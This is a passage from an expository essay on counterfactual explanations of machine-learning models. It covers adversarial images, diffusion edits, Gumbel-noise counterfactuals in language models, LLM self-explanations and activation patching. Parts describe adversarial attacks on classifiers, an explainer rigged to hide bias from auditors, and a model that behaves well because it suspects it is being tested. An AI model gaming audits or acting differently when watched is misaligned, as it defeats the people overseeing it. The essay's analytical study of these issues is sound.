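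Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They cite work by Su and colleagues, who changed only one pixel and, in most cases, still got a network to mislabel the image. Such a change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images can also be physically possible. Other researchers have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras, and fooled classifiers with the photographs. Browne and Swift conclude that explanations and attacks are formally the same. They differ in what the inputs mean to people, since an applicant understands "your income" but not the red value of pixel 30,112.

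Freiesleben disagrees, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be, and because a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example can be a little farther away. To support the first difference, Freiesleben imagines a perfect classifier of handwritten digits. The closest image to a given 3 that this classifier would call a 9 is a counterfactual, and it would be an actual 9 that resembles the 3. Since the classifier never misclassifies an image, it has no adversarial examples.

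The argument shows that the two concepts differ, but it does not help someone with an imperfect classifier decide whether an altered image is an adversarial example in Freiesleben's sense. That requires knowing the image's correct label, which is easy for a picture of a cat, but it is unclear what the correct label for a loan application would be. Browne and Swift point out that when an institution uses a model to make a decision, the output determines what happens to the person, and there is no independent fact for it to match. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) avoids the question by distinguishing adversarial examples from other counterfactuals by the size of the change. It trains networks on counterfactuals and reuses those with sufficiently small changes as adversarial examples.

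Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods themselves. Suppose that near the input x, the model's score is roughly f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, and that we want a score of s. With a suitable setting of λ, the change that Wachter and colleagues' method finds under the Euclidean distance is

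δ = (s − f(x)) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With s = 0, this is also the step that DeepFool takes, and DeepFool is a method for attacking classifiers. For our photograph of a cat, the formula gives a change of half a brightness step in every value.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran three attacks and two explainers on tabular data on income, bail and credit. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. When an attack and an explainer were of the same type, their rankings correlated, on average, at between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with typically 0.6 to 0.9 for methods of different types. The high figures are unsurprising because the researchers used Euclidean distance throughout and let every feature vary, so methods of the same type were solving almost the same problem. But they show that an explainer's purpose has no effect on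 its output unless someone builds that purpose into the distance or the constraints.

### Changing the order

An adversarial image looks almost identical to the original, so even a distance that matched human perception perfectly would count the two as extremely close. Freiesleben gives this as a reason to doubt that a better distance would solve the problem. Lewis gave approximate similarity little or no weight because he faced the same obstacle.

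Another idea is to compare images by the features a network has learned. Freiesleben calls this promising, but warns that a single learned feature often responds to several unrelated things. Distances between learned features can also concentrate, as *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes for systems that retrieve documents for language models.

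A more common approach is to stay near the data manifold, the thin region of the input space where real data lie. C-CHVAE, for example, uses one network to compress each input into a short code and another to turn codes back into inputs. It searches for the smallest change to the code that alters the decision. Since every code produces something resembling the training data, the search should avoid meaningless noise.

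This excludes many adversarial examples, but not all, because a classifier can still get a realistic-looking input wrong. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that C-CHVAE and an attack called the natural adversarial example have the same objective if they use the same pair of networks and C-CHVAE holds no protected features fixed.

We could also keep the same distance measure and change the classifier. Adversarial training trains a network to give the right label even under the small changes to each image that most mislead it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) notes that attacks on undefended models often produce imperceptible noise, whereas the aim here is for only meaningful changes to alter the decision. In our linear example, suppose training made every weight ten times smaller and left the cat's score at −2.95. The smallest change that alters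 the decision would then be five brightness steps per value instead of half a step.

However, robust classifiers are often less accurate on ordinary images. We would expect this if Ilyas and colleagues are right, because robust training discourages the network from using patterns that help to predict the label. A counterfactual about the robust classifier also doesn't explain the original one, so a hospital can't use it to understand the system it already has.

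### Holding attributes fixed

The second reply leaves the classifier unchanged and adds conditions. The simplest is to hold all the pixels outside a chosen region fixed. To find out what would make a face count as smiling, we could allow changes only around the mouth. *FiRe* (2026) objects that a fixed region may not fit the evidence the classifier uses as the image changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) therefore uses the classifier's gradients to determine the region. But regions help little with attributes such as age, which affect the whole face, and they don't rule out invisible changes inside the region.

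Holding attributes fixed would be better than holding pixels fixed. Most recent methods attempt this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These methods work backwards from a photograph to the noise that would have produced it, change a description of the picture, and regenerate the picture from the same noise. The noise carries details that the description leaves out, such as pose and layout.

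This does not guarantee that the other attributes stay the same. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) described the problem for earlier generators: asked to add a moustache to a picture of a woman, a generator might fail, or might remove features that it associates with women. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found another cause in the generation process itself. To make a requested change clearly visible, diffusion models usually exaggerate the influence of the description. They draw images x with probability proportional to

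p(x) · p(a | x)^ω

Here a is the whole list of attributes, and p(a | x) is the probability that image x has them. Raising ω above 1 favours images that show the attributes more strongly. But the list includes the attributes that were supposed to stay the same. If we edit an image of a young man to make him smile, the list is "smiling, male, young", and the model exaggerates all three.

Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification. In their examples, making a person smile also made them look older and added glasses, and changing the breast density in a mammogram added more of the circular markers that clinics place on the skin.

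Their solution divides the attributes into those that the change affects and those that should stay fixed, and gives each group its own exponent:

p(x) · p(affected | x)^ω₁ · p(fixed | x)^ω₂

They can then raise ω₁ without raising ω₂. To measure the effect, they used a separate classifier and recorded how much more easily it recognised each attribute than in images made without exaggeration. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, the ordinary method added 10.7 points to the score for attributes that should have stayed the same. Two older methods added 9.0 and 5.7 points, and the new method added 0.6. When they changed whether the X-ray showed a disease, the new method added 18.8 points to the score for the disease and 0.6 to the score for the other attributes.

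The ordinary method broke no condition in the fixed set Γ. "The person is male" was true before and after the change, although how strongly the picture showed it changed. A ceteris paribus conditional holds truth values fixed, so a yes-or-no statement is too weak a condition for an attribute that comes in degrees.

The method also requires someone to specify which attributes belong in which group. Xia and colleagues assumed that sex, race and disease were independent, so when they changed one, they counted any change in the others as an error. If one attribute did influence another, the image should change in both. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, let users switch named concepts on and off while respecting the correlations between features. The choice between holding the other features fixed and letting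 them change with the edited one therefore also arises with images.

In one test of classifiers that had learned a shortcut, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, trained a classifier to recognise blond hair on faces where hair colour almost always went with gender. The shortest route across its decision boundary changes everything the classifier associates with blondness, so an older method, DAE, altered hair colour, gender and makeup at once.

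The DiDAE method describes each image as a combination of directions in the space of features that a large pretrained network has learned. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one concept. DiDAE then moves the image along a single direction, as far as the most extreme value in a set of real images, and generates the resulting image. The limit applies to each direction separately, so it does not guarantee that the combination is realistic.

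They compared six methods on artificial images of squares, on faces, and on tissue samples where the hospital gave away whether there was a tumour. The table gives the percentage of images for which each method changed the decision in a way that also carried over to other models, which is their test for ruling out adversarial examples:

| Method | Squares | Faces | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
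| DAE | 0.0 | 53.6 | 41.8 |
| DiME | 8.0 | 19.5 | 49.5 |
| ACE | 1.2 | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| FastDiME | 6.9 | 8.4 | 34.6 |
| SCE | 92.1 | 96.5 | 43.0 |
| DiDAE | 81.9 | 58.9 | 58.3 |

SCE seems to be by far the best method for faces, but when Bender and colleagues looked at a random sample of its images, they often found masks and textures painted over the faces. Such patterns can fool several models at once, so they pass the test without showing anything meaningful. The researchers acknowledge that their measures cannot distinguish these patterns from real changes, and suggest having people judge the images without knowing which method made them.

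They put more trust in a practical test. They added the altered images to the training data with correct labels and measured how much of the classifier's remaining error this removed. For faces, DiDAE's images removed 35.5% and SCE's removed 23.4%, though the SCE figure comes from a single run. For the squares, SCE's images removed 90.6% and DiDAE's removed 77.0%. Meaningless patterns are less likely to score well on this test, because the classifier learns nothing about hair from them. But the test measures how useful the images are for training, not how well they explain a decision to a person.

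The method also uncovered a shortcut that nobody had reported. A classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars was relying on railway tracks, and it labelled a picture of an empty track "freight car". But many of the altered pictures rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so although they showed what the classifier responds to, they were far from the smallest change.

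### Small shifts, different advice

A small change to an input can leave the decision the same but alter the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed how a dishonest lender could use this. They trained a model together with a small shift to the input, such as half a year added to a man's age. When an auditor runs an explainer on the original data, men and women need changes of about the same size to get a loan. When the lender first adds the shift to the men's data, the explainer finds smaller changes for them. These were between 2 and 20 times smaller across several explainers and datasets, and the models were no less accurate.

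The trick works because these explainers improve a candidate step by step and can stop before finding the nearest accepted input. The model is built so that a search from a man's real data stops at a distant accepted input, while a search from the shifted data stops at a nearby one.

This is a failure of the search, not of the idea of a closest world. Starting from the shifted data, the explainer found an accepted input closer to the man's real data than the one it found when it started from the real data. Its answer for the real data was therefore not the closest, although the sentence it supported was still true. If the explainer had found the closest accepted input each time, the lender could not have done this, because moving an input changes its distance to the nearest accepted input by at most the distance moved. Slack and colleagues found that adding noise to the starting point, allowing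 fewer features to change, or using a simpler model made the explainers more robust.

An exact search would keep the size of the change stable, but the advice could still change abruptly. If a pay rise and extra savings are almost equally small changes for an applicant, a tiny difference in her data can determine which one is smaller. Explainers that return the nearest real example with a different decision are especially prone to this in high dimensions, because distance concentration makes many examples almost equally near.

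The closest accepted input also lies on or just beyond the decision boundary, so small changes to the model can cause it to be rejected. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) lets users choose how confident the model should be in the new decision, which moves the suggested input away from the boundary. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) aims for changes that still work if a person carries them out imperfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys methods that return a region of acceptable inputs, or that estimate how likely an explanation is to remain valid after retraining.

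*Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested how far such protection extends by applying six robust methods and two standard ones to neural networks for four tabular datasets, then making eight kinds of changes to the networks. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change. Like "other things being equal", "robust" is therefore incomplete until someone says which changes it covers. The robust methods also all give up some closeness, so an applicant has to change more than the minimum to follow their advice.

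### What this means for Lewis

Lewis's theory lets context determine which worlds belong in which sphere, so the examples in this section don't refute it. They are, however, good evidence that Euclidean distance between pixel values is a bad way to draw the spheres when explaining what a classifier detects in a picture.

But if we may choose any order that gives sensible answers, we might choose one that hides the classifier's faults. An order that always placed pictures of real dogs closer than altered cats would produce explanations that people find natural, but it would conceal that half a brightness step is enough to change the decision.

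The order doesn't matter when the "if" part of a sentence specifies every pixel, because only one input fits it and the sentence's truth doesn't depend on distance. The claim that our altered cat would have been labelled "dog" is an example. The order does matter when someone adds that no smaller change would have been enough, or when the "if" part leaves most of the image open, as in "if she had been smiling, the classifier would have chosen a different label".

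To apply Lewis's semantics, we must already know in which worlds "she is smiling" is true. We can look up a loan applicant's income in her data, but no pixel in a photograph records whether she is smiling, so a person or another model has to decide which images count as smiles before anyone can look for the closest one.

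## Changing the text given to a language model

A letter seems easier to alter than a photograph, because anyone can read it and replace a word. Suppose a bank uses a language model to accept or refuse loan applicants based on their letters, and the model refuses a woman who wrote "I have missed a payment." What would the model have decided if she had not missed one?

The obvious edit is to insert "not". The Hamming distance handles even this edit poorly because it compares inputs position by position. The new word shifts "missed", "a" and "payment" one place, so the two sentences differ at four positions. The edit distance handles this better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, which here is 1. Researchers can count edits in letters, words or tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

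But the number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. "There is one payment I failed to make" gives the bank the same information as the original despite being eight word edits away, while the version with "not" is only one edit away and means the opposite.

Words also depend on each other. Changing one payment to three means "payment" has to become plural. Changing "my husband" to "my wife" may change what a reader assumes about the applicant's own sex. Changing "I declined to pay" to "I refused to pay" keeps the facts but makes her sound hostile. A letter doesn't have a separate box for each fact, as a loan form does, so somebody has to decide what the features are before deciding which of them to hold fixed.

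### What could stay the same

There are at least four candidates:

| Held fixed | Possible new version of "I have missed a payment" | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as possible | "I have not missed a payment" | A tiny edit can reverse the meaning |
| The meaning | "There is one payment I failed to make" | It tests only whether the wording matters |
| The style | "I have paid every bill on time" | It makes a broader claim than the question asked about |
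| All attributes but one | The whole letter, rewritten for someone who never missed a payment | Someone has to list the attributes and decide which depend on the change |

In the last row, we again have to choose between holding other features fixed and letting them change with the edited one. If her letter later apologises for the missed payment, keeping the apology makes the letter incoherent, but removing it changes the tone.

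Computer code is one of the few kinds of text whose meaning we can hold fixed exactly. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. The language model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the parameters were named "a" and "b", the model made this mistake once in 30. The function computes the same thing under either pair of names, so the names explain most of the errors.

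Tests on ordinary prose are rarely this clean. In another of their cases, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. We could call the substitution a change of wording or, since "hooked" suggests addiction, a change of meaning.

Karvonen and colleagues found such cases by having one language model look for surprising behaviour in another, propose 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and compare how often the behaviour occurred before and after each edit. Other checks removed edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that changed with any small rewording, such as a story's heroine being named Sarah rather than Anna. The remaining cases therefore have unusually clear causes.

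Software can also score how similar two texts are in meaning. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, applied such a score to film reviews that language models had first judged positive or negative and then edited to reverse that verdict. For the largest Llama model they tested, the average similarity was 0.97, although 82% of the edits reversed the verdict. The score barely reflects the one difference that mattered, probably because most of each review still describes the same film.

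### Randomness as one of the conditions

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and each token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. A sampler then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

The same prompt can produce a different answer if the sampler draws again. The bank's model might refuse the applicant on Monday and accept an identical letter on Tuesday. The counterfactual "If she had sent the letter she did send, the model would have refused her" can then be false, even though she sent that letter and the model refused her. This violates centering, because our description of the actual world left out the random draw that helped determine the outcome.

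One remedy is to make the model always choose the most probable token. That removes the randomness, but the resulting system runs differently from the one that refused the applicant. Karvonen and colleagues instead treat the frequency of an answer as the outcome, as in the drop from 26 errors to 1. This shows how an edit changes the model's tendencies, but not what would have happened on the occasion when it refused her. To find that out, we have to treat the random draw as part of the input and hold it fixed.

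### Reusing the noise

The Gumbel-max method separates the network's calculation from the randomness. For each possible token, it draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's logit. It then chooses the token with the highest total. This method chooses each token with exactly the probability that the network gave it.

Suppose there are only two tokens:

| | First token | Second token |
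|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 2 | 1 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Original total | **2.1** | 1.5 |
| Logit after an edit to the prompt | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| New total with the same noise | **1.9** | 1.7 |

The model chooses the first token both times. The noise adds 0.4 more to the second token's score than to the first's, so the choice changes only if the first token's lead in logits falls below 0.4. With fresh noise, the model would choose the second token with probability 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35%, and we might wrongly attribute the switch to the edit.

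Often we have the text but no record of the noise. But because the first token won originally, we know the noise didn't favour the second by more than 1. The edit changes the choice only if the noise favoured the second by between 0.6 and 1. Given that the first token won, the chance of that is about 12%.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) recorded the state of the random number generator at every step so that they could reproduce the noise. In one test, a Llama model had written a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses everything. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh noise, the story soon diverged from the original. With the original noise, it stayed the same until she sighted the island, but then Maeve got her lost love back. Deleting the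 word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the story's last few words.

They also made 4,000 one-token changes to replies from two models with about 8 billion parameters each. At every setting they tried, reusing the noise kept the rest of the reply closer to the original. But the noise is tied to positions in the text, so once the new version is a word longer or shorter, noise that helped to choose one word affects its neighbour instead. The method therefore can't keep two versions aligned indefinitely.

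In another experiment, Chatzi and colleagues had the Llama model invent census records and then changed each person's sex. They either kept all other attributes listed before income the same or let those between sex and income change too. Either way, most incomes stayed the same or moved in the direction that favours men. Comparing median incomes would have missed this, because the invented men and women had the same median. The results also depend on the order of the record, because a model's later words can't influence its earlier ones. Education came after income in these records, so changing a person's sex could not affect income through education, though it might in real life.

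Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, asked what a given text would have been if the model itself had been different. They infer the noise at each position in three steps:

1. Draw a total for the token that won, using the original model's logits.
2. Draw totals for all the other tokens, with the winner's total as an upper limit.
3. Subtract the original logits from the totals, which leaves the noise.

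They then add this noise to the altered model's logits and again choose the highest total at each step.

One of their altered models was a version of GPT2-XL that other researchers' software had edited to place the Louvre in Rome. This edit was the most precise of the methods they tested, but it still changed about 10–15% of the text in sentences that had nothing to do with the Louvre. They also took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. In the counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. For example, one sentence had Bernard le Gendre founding the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and its counterfactual version had Pope Hadrian founding it in Rome in 1108.

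### Why the noise is an assumption

Other samplers pick tokens with the same probabilities but give different counterfactuals. A common one lines the tokens up in a fixed order along the interval from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a random number. Suppose the order is red, blue, green, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the random number is 0.75. The sampler picks blue, which covers 0.5 to 0.8. An edit then changes the probabilities to 10%, 60% and 30%. Blue now covers 0.1 to 0.7, so the same number picks green, even though blue has become twice as likely. If blue came first in the order, any number that picked it before the edit would still pick it afterwards.

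Gumbel-max would certainly keep blue here. It has a property called counterfactual stability, which means another token can replace the original only if the edit raises that token's probability by a larger factor than the original's. Chatzi and colleagues found that the interval sampler also kept replies closer to the original than fresh noise did, but less close than Gumbel-max did. This doesn't show that Gumbel-max is right, because it favours similarity to the original by design.

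Ravfogel and colleagues explain that no amount of data on a model's outputs can settle which mechanism to use. They defend theirs with a 1927 theory of choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each option has a fixed value plus independent noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen. With three or more options, only Gumbel noise makes this theory match a language model's probabilities. But we don't have to adopt Thurstone's theory, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms are also counterfactually stable.

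*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing the noise always raises the probability of the token the model originally wrote. In our example, knowing that the first token won before the edit raises its chance of winning afterwards from 65% to 88%. Ravfogel and colleagues' 45.4% for Paris therefore probably overstates how often the edited model would name Paris with fresh noise.

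We may not want to keep the same token. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to "Is this bridge safe?" and we change "safe" to "dangerous". Reusing the old noise makes "Yes" more likely, but if we want to hold the model's assessment of the bridge fixed, the answer should become "No".

Sharing noise is less controversial when the only aim is to compare models fairly. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), giving different models the same noise produced the same benchmark conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples.

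### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

We can ask the model for an altered text instead of searching for one. It might reply, "If the patient's blood pressure had been 110, I would have predicted a low risk." To check this claim, we give the model the altered description in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer.

Checking whether the change was the smallest is much harder, because nobody can try every possible text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by generating their texts from small tables. Each text described a person or a house using two to four features, and the model had to predict whether the person had a high income or heart disease, or whether the house had a high price. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so they could record the model's decision on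 every one.

They then scored the models' own counterfactuals in three ways. Validity is the percentage that actually change the answer. Excess distance is

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original description, x′ is the model's suggestion, and x* is the closest description that gets a different answer. The distance d runs from 0 to 1, and they averaged the excess over the valid suggestions. Exact match is the percentage of suggestions that are as close as possible.

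When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 achieved 100% validity on all three tasks, but its excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. Asked what would make a house expensive, it described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That answer is true but almost useless, because a much smaller change would have been enough.

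When they asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The valid suggestions were now close to the best possible, but exact matches remained rare:

| Exact match when asked for the smallest change | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 7.3% | 10.9% |
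| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9% | 11.6% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7% | 9.5% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| o3 | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain o3's failures, because o3 always identified the nearest of four descriptions in a separate test. Unstable decisions don't explain the failures either. For Llama, 91.4% of the invalid suggestions stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. The researchers also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written chains of reasoning and found no attempt to predict its own answers. DeepSeek often reasoned about some other model's decision boundary. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

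The older open models that Kalyvas and colleagues tested in 2026 appear to do better. In film reviews, the share of edits that reversed the model's verdict rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% in the Qwen family. But the task is easier, since replacing insults with praise will usually reverse a verdict, and nobody knows what the smallest sufficient edit was. In their example, the edit turns a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into one that is engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising, although changing one of the three criticisms might have been enough.

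An explanation that looks more careful can be less accurate. Kalyvas and colleagues had the largest Qwen model first list the words behind its verdict on a review, then change only those words. Its edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but the share of edits that reversed the verdict fell from 94% to 83%.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

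Newer models have had a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to explain their answers in their own words. Other models then had to predict the answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. If accuracy is a₀ without it and a₁ with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

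which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Raising accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, scores 25%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained real information about what they would do, but left most of the errors in place.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

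The altered questions in this test came from real records that differed in at most two features. The paper criticises earlier tests for changing one concept at a time, which can't reveal how features interact. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, likewise found that explanations helped people and models predict answers, but that the size of the benefit depended on how they constructed the altered questions. An explanation's score therefore depends partly on what the tester chose to hold fixed.

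Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. The trained models did much better on new cases, about as well as the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation. But this improvement may not come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues suggests that models do have some self-knowledge, since a model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer. The two studies used different tasks, and the test that found no self-knowledge used only small models.

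Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to report how its answer would change without a cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. The reports it was trained on described its behaviour before training, but training changed some of that behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour implied different reports, the model's report matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. The reports matched the new behaviour only if training also kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

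We have little reason to rely on such reports for a hint or a missed payment, because anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues point out that cases are harder when no clean edit exists. If a model behaves well because it suspects, without saying so, that someone is testing it, we can't simply delete the suspicion from the prompt.

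## Holding activations fixed inside the network

If a model suspects that someone is testing it, that suspicion must be encoded somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers can overwrite an activation while the network runs and see how the output changes. But later activations depend on earlier ones, much as an applicant's savings depend on her salary, so the researchers must choose whether to recompute the later ones or freeze them at their old values.

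### Total, direct and indirect effects

A network with two activations, a and b, computes b = max(0, 1 − a) and outputs a + b. On the actual input, a is 1, so b is 0 and the output is 1. What would the output have been if a had been 0?

| Change | a | b | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Set a to 0 and recompute b | 0 | 1 | 1 | total: 0 |
| Set a to 0 and freeze b | 0 | 0 | 0 | direct: −1 |
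| Keep a, but give b the value it would have if a were 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | indirect: +1 |

The total effect of changing an activation is how much the output changes when we recompute everything that follows. To measure the direct effect, we change the activation but keep all the others at their original values. To measure the indirect effect, we keep the activation at its original value and give the later ones the values they would have had after the change. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the output is a plain sum, but in most networks they don't.

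"If a had been 0, the output would have been 0" is true if we freeze b and false if we recompute it. The network can't reach the frozen state by itself, because its equations never make a and b both 0. If only states that obey the equations counted as possible worlds, no world would have a at 0 with b held fixed, so strict evaluation would make every conclusion true. Freezing gives a definite answer because it overrides the equation for b as well as the value of a, like a second miracle in Lewis's story.

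### Self-repair

Something similar to the second row happens in real language models. Each layer adds its output to a running total for each position in the text. Attention layers, which consist of several heads, bring in information from other positions, and MLP layers process the information at one position. At the end, the network rescales the total to a standard size and converts it into logits. A layer's direct effect on a token's logit is therefore roughly what the layer itself adds, which is easy to calculate.

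McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output to remove its contribution, and recomputed the rest. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

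In the examples studied, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and had earlier been proposed as the reason models learn such backups.

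*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

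Part of this self-repair is a side effect of the final rescaling. Removing a head's output usually makes the running total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left in the total counts for more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as rough. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed.

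### Patching an activation or a path

Ablation shows what happens without a component. Activation patching tests what information a component carries, by giving it the value it had on another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a simple case with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
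3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one, and recompute everything that depends on it.

The second prompt and every activation that doesn't depend on the replaced one stay fixed, so the result is a total effect. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation was enough to produce that answer in this context. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged answer to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, but self-repair could also leave the answer unchanged. In our small network, replacing *a* doesn't change the output, even though *a* supplies all of it on the actual input.

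Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. A common shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output at the network's current activations. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains that this misses curvature between the old and new values. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. The shortcut also fails in our small network. At a = 1, software usually takes the slope of max(0, 1 − a) to be zero, so attribution patching predicts that setting a to 0 lowers the output by 1. This matches the direct effect, but the total effect is zero.

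Path patching follows a single route from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver:

1. Save the activations from both prompts.
2. Run the second prompt with the sender's output from the first. Freeze the other components between sender and receiver at their values for the second prompt, and record what the receiver now computes.
3. Run the second prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and recompute everything after it.

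Activation patching lets everything downstream of the change update, whereas path patching freezes every route except the chosen one. Our network has two routes from a to the output. If the new value of a reaches only the final sum, the output is 0, which is the direct effect in the table. If it reaches only b, the output is 2, the indirect effect.

### Choosing the replacement value

To test what would happen "if this head had not produced this output," researchers have to choose a replacement output. They usually choose zero, the head's average output, or its output on another input (called resampling).

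Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it may be far from anything the head normally produces. Rushing and Nanda compared zero, average and resampled values for one head in a small model, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Ablation shrank the running total, and so amplified what was left, on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with the average, and all of them with zero. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Resampling uses a value that the head does produce, but the result depends on which other input supplied it. Single replacements gave such noisy results that McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation.

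*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of the other prompt matters. The paper examines how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. Swapping the two names in the other prompt still leaves a repeated name, while using three unrelated names leaves heads that detect repetition with nothing to detect. With unrelated names, one of the four heads of one such type ranks second in importance, but all four would drop out of the top 26 with swapped names.

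Patching in opposite directions measures different things. We can put an attention head's output from the altered prompt into a run on the original, or its original output into a run on the altered prompt. Suppose a network outputs the larger of a and b, both of which are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Changing a to 0 in the original run leaves the output at 1, because b is still 1. Changing a to 1 in the altered run raises the output from 0 to 1.

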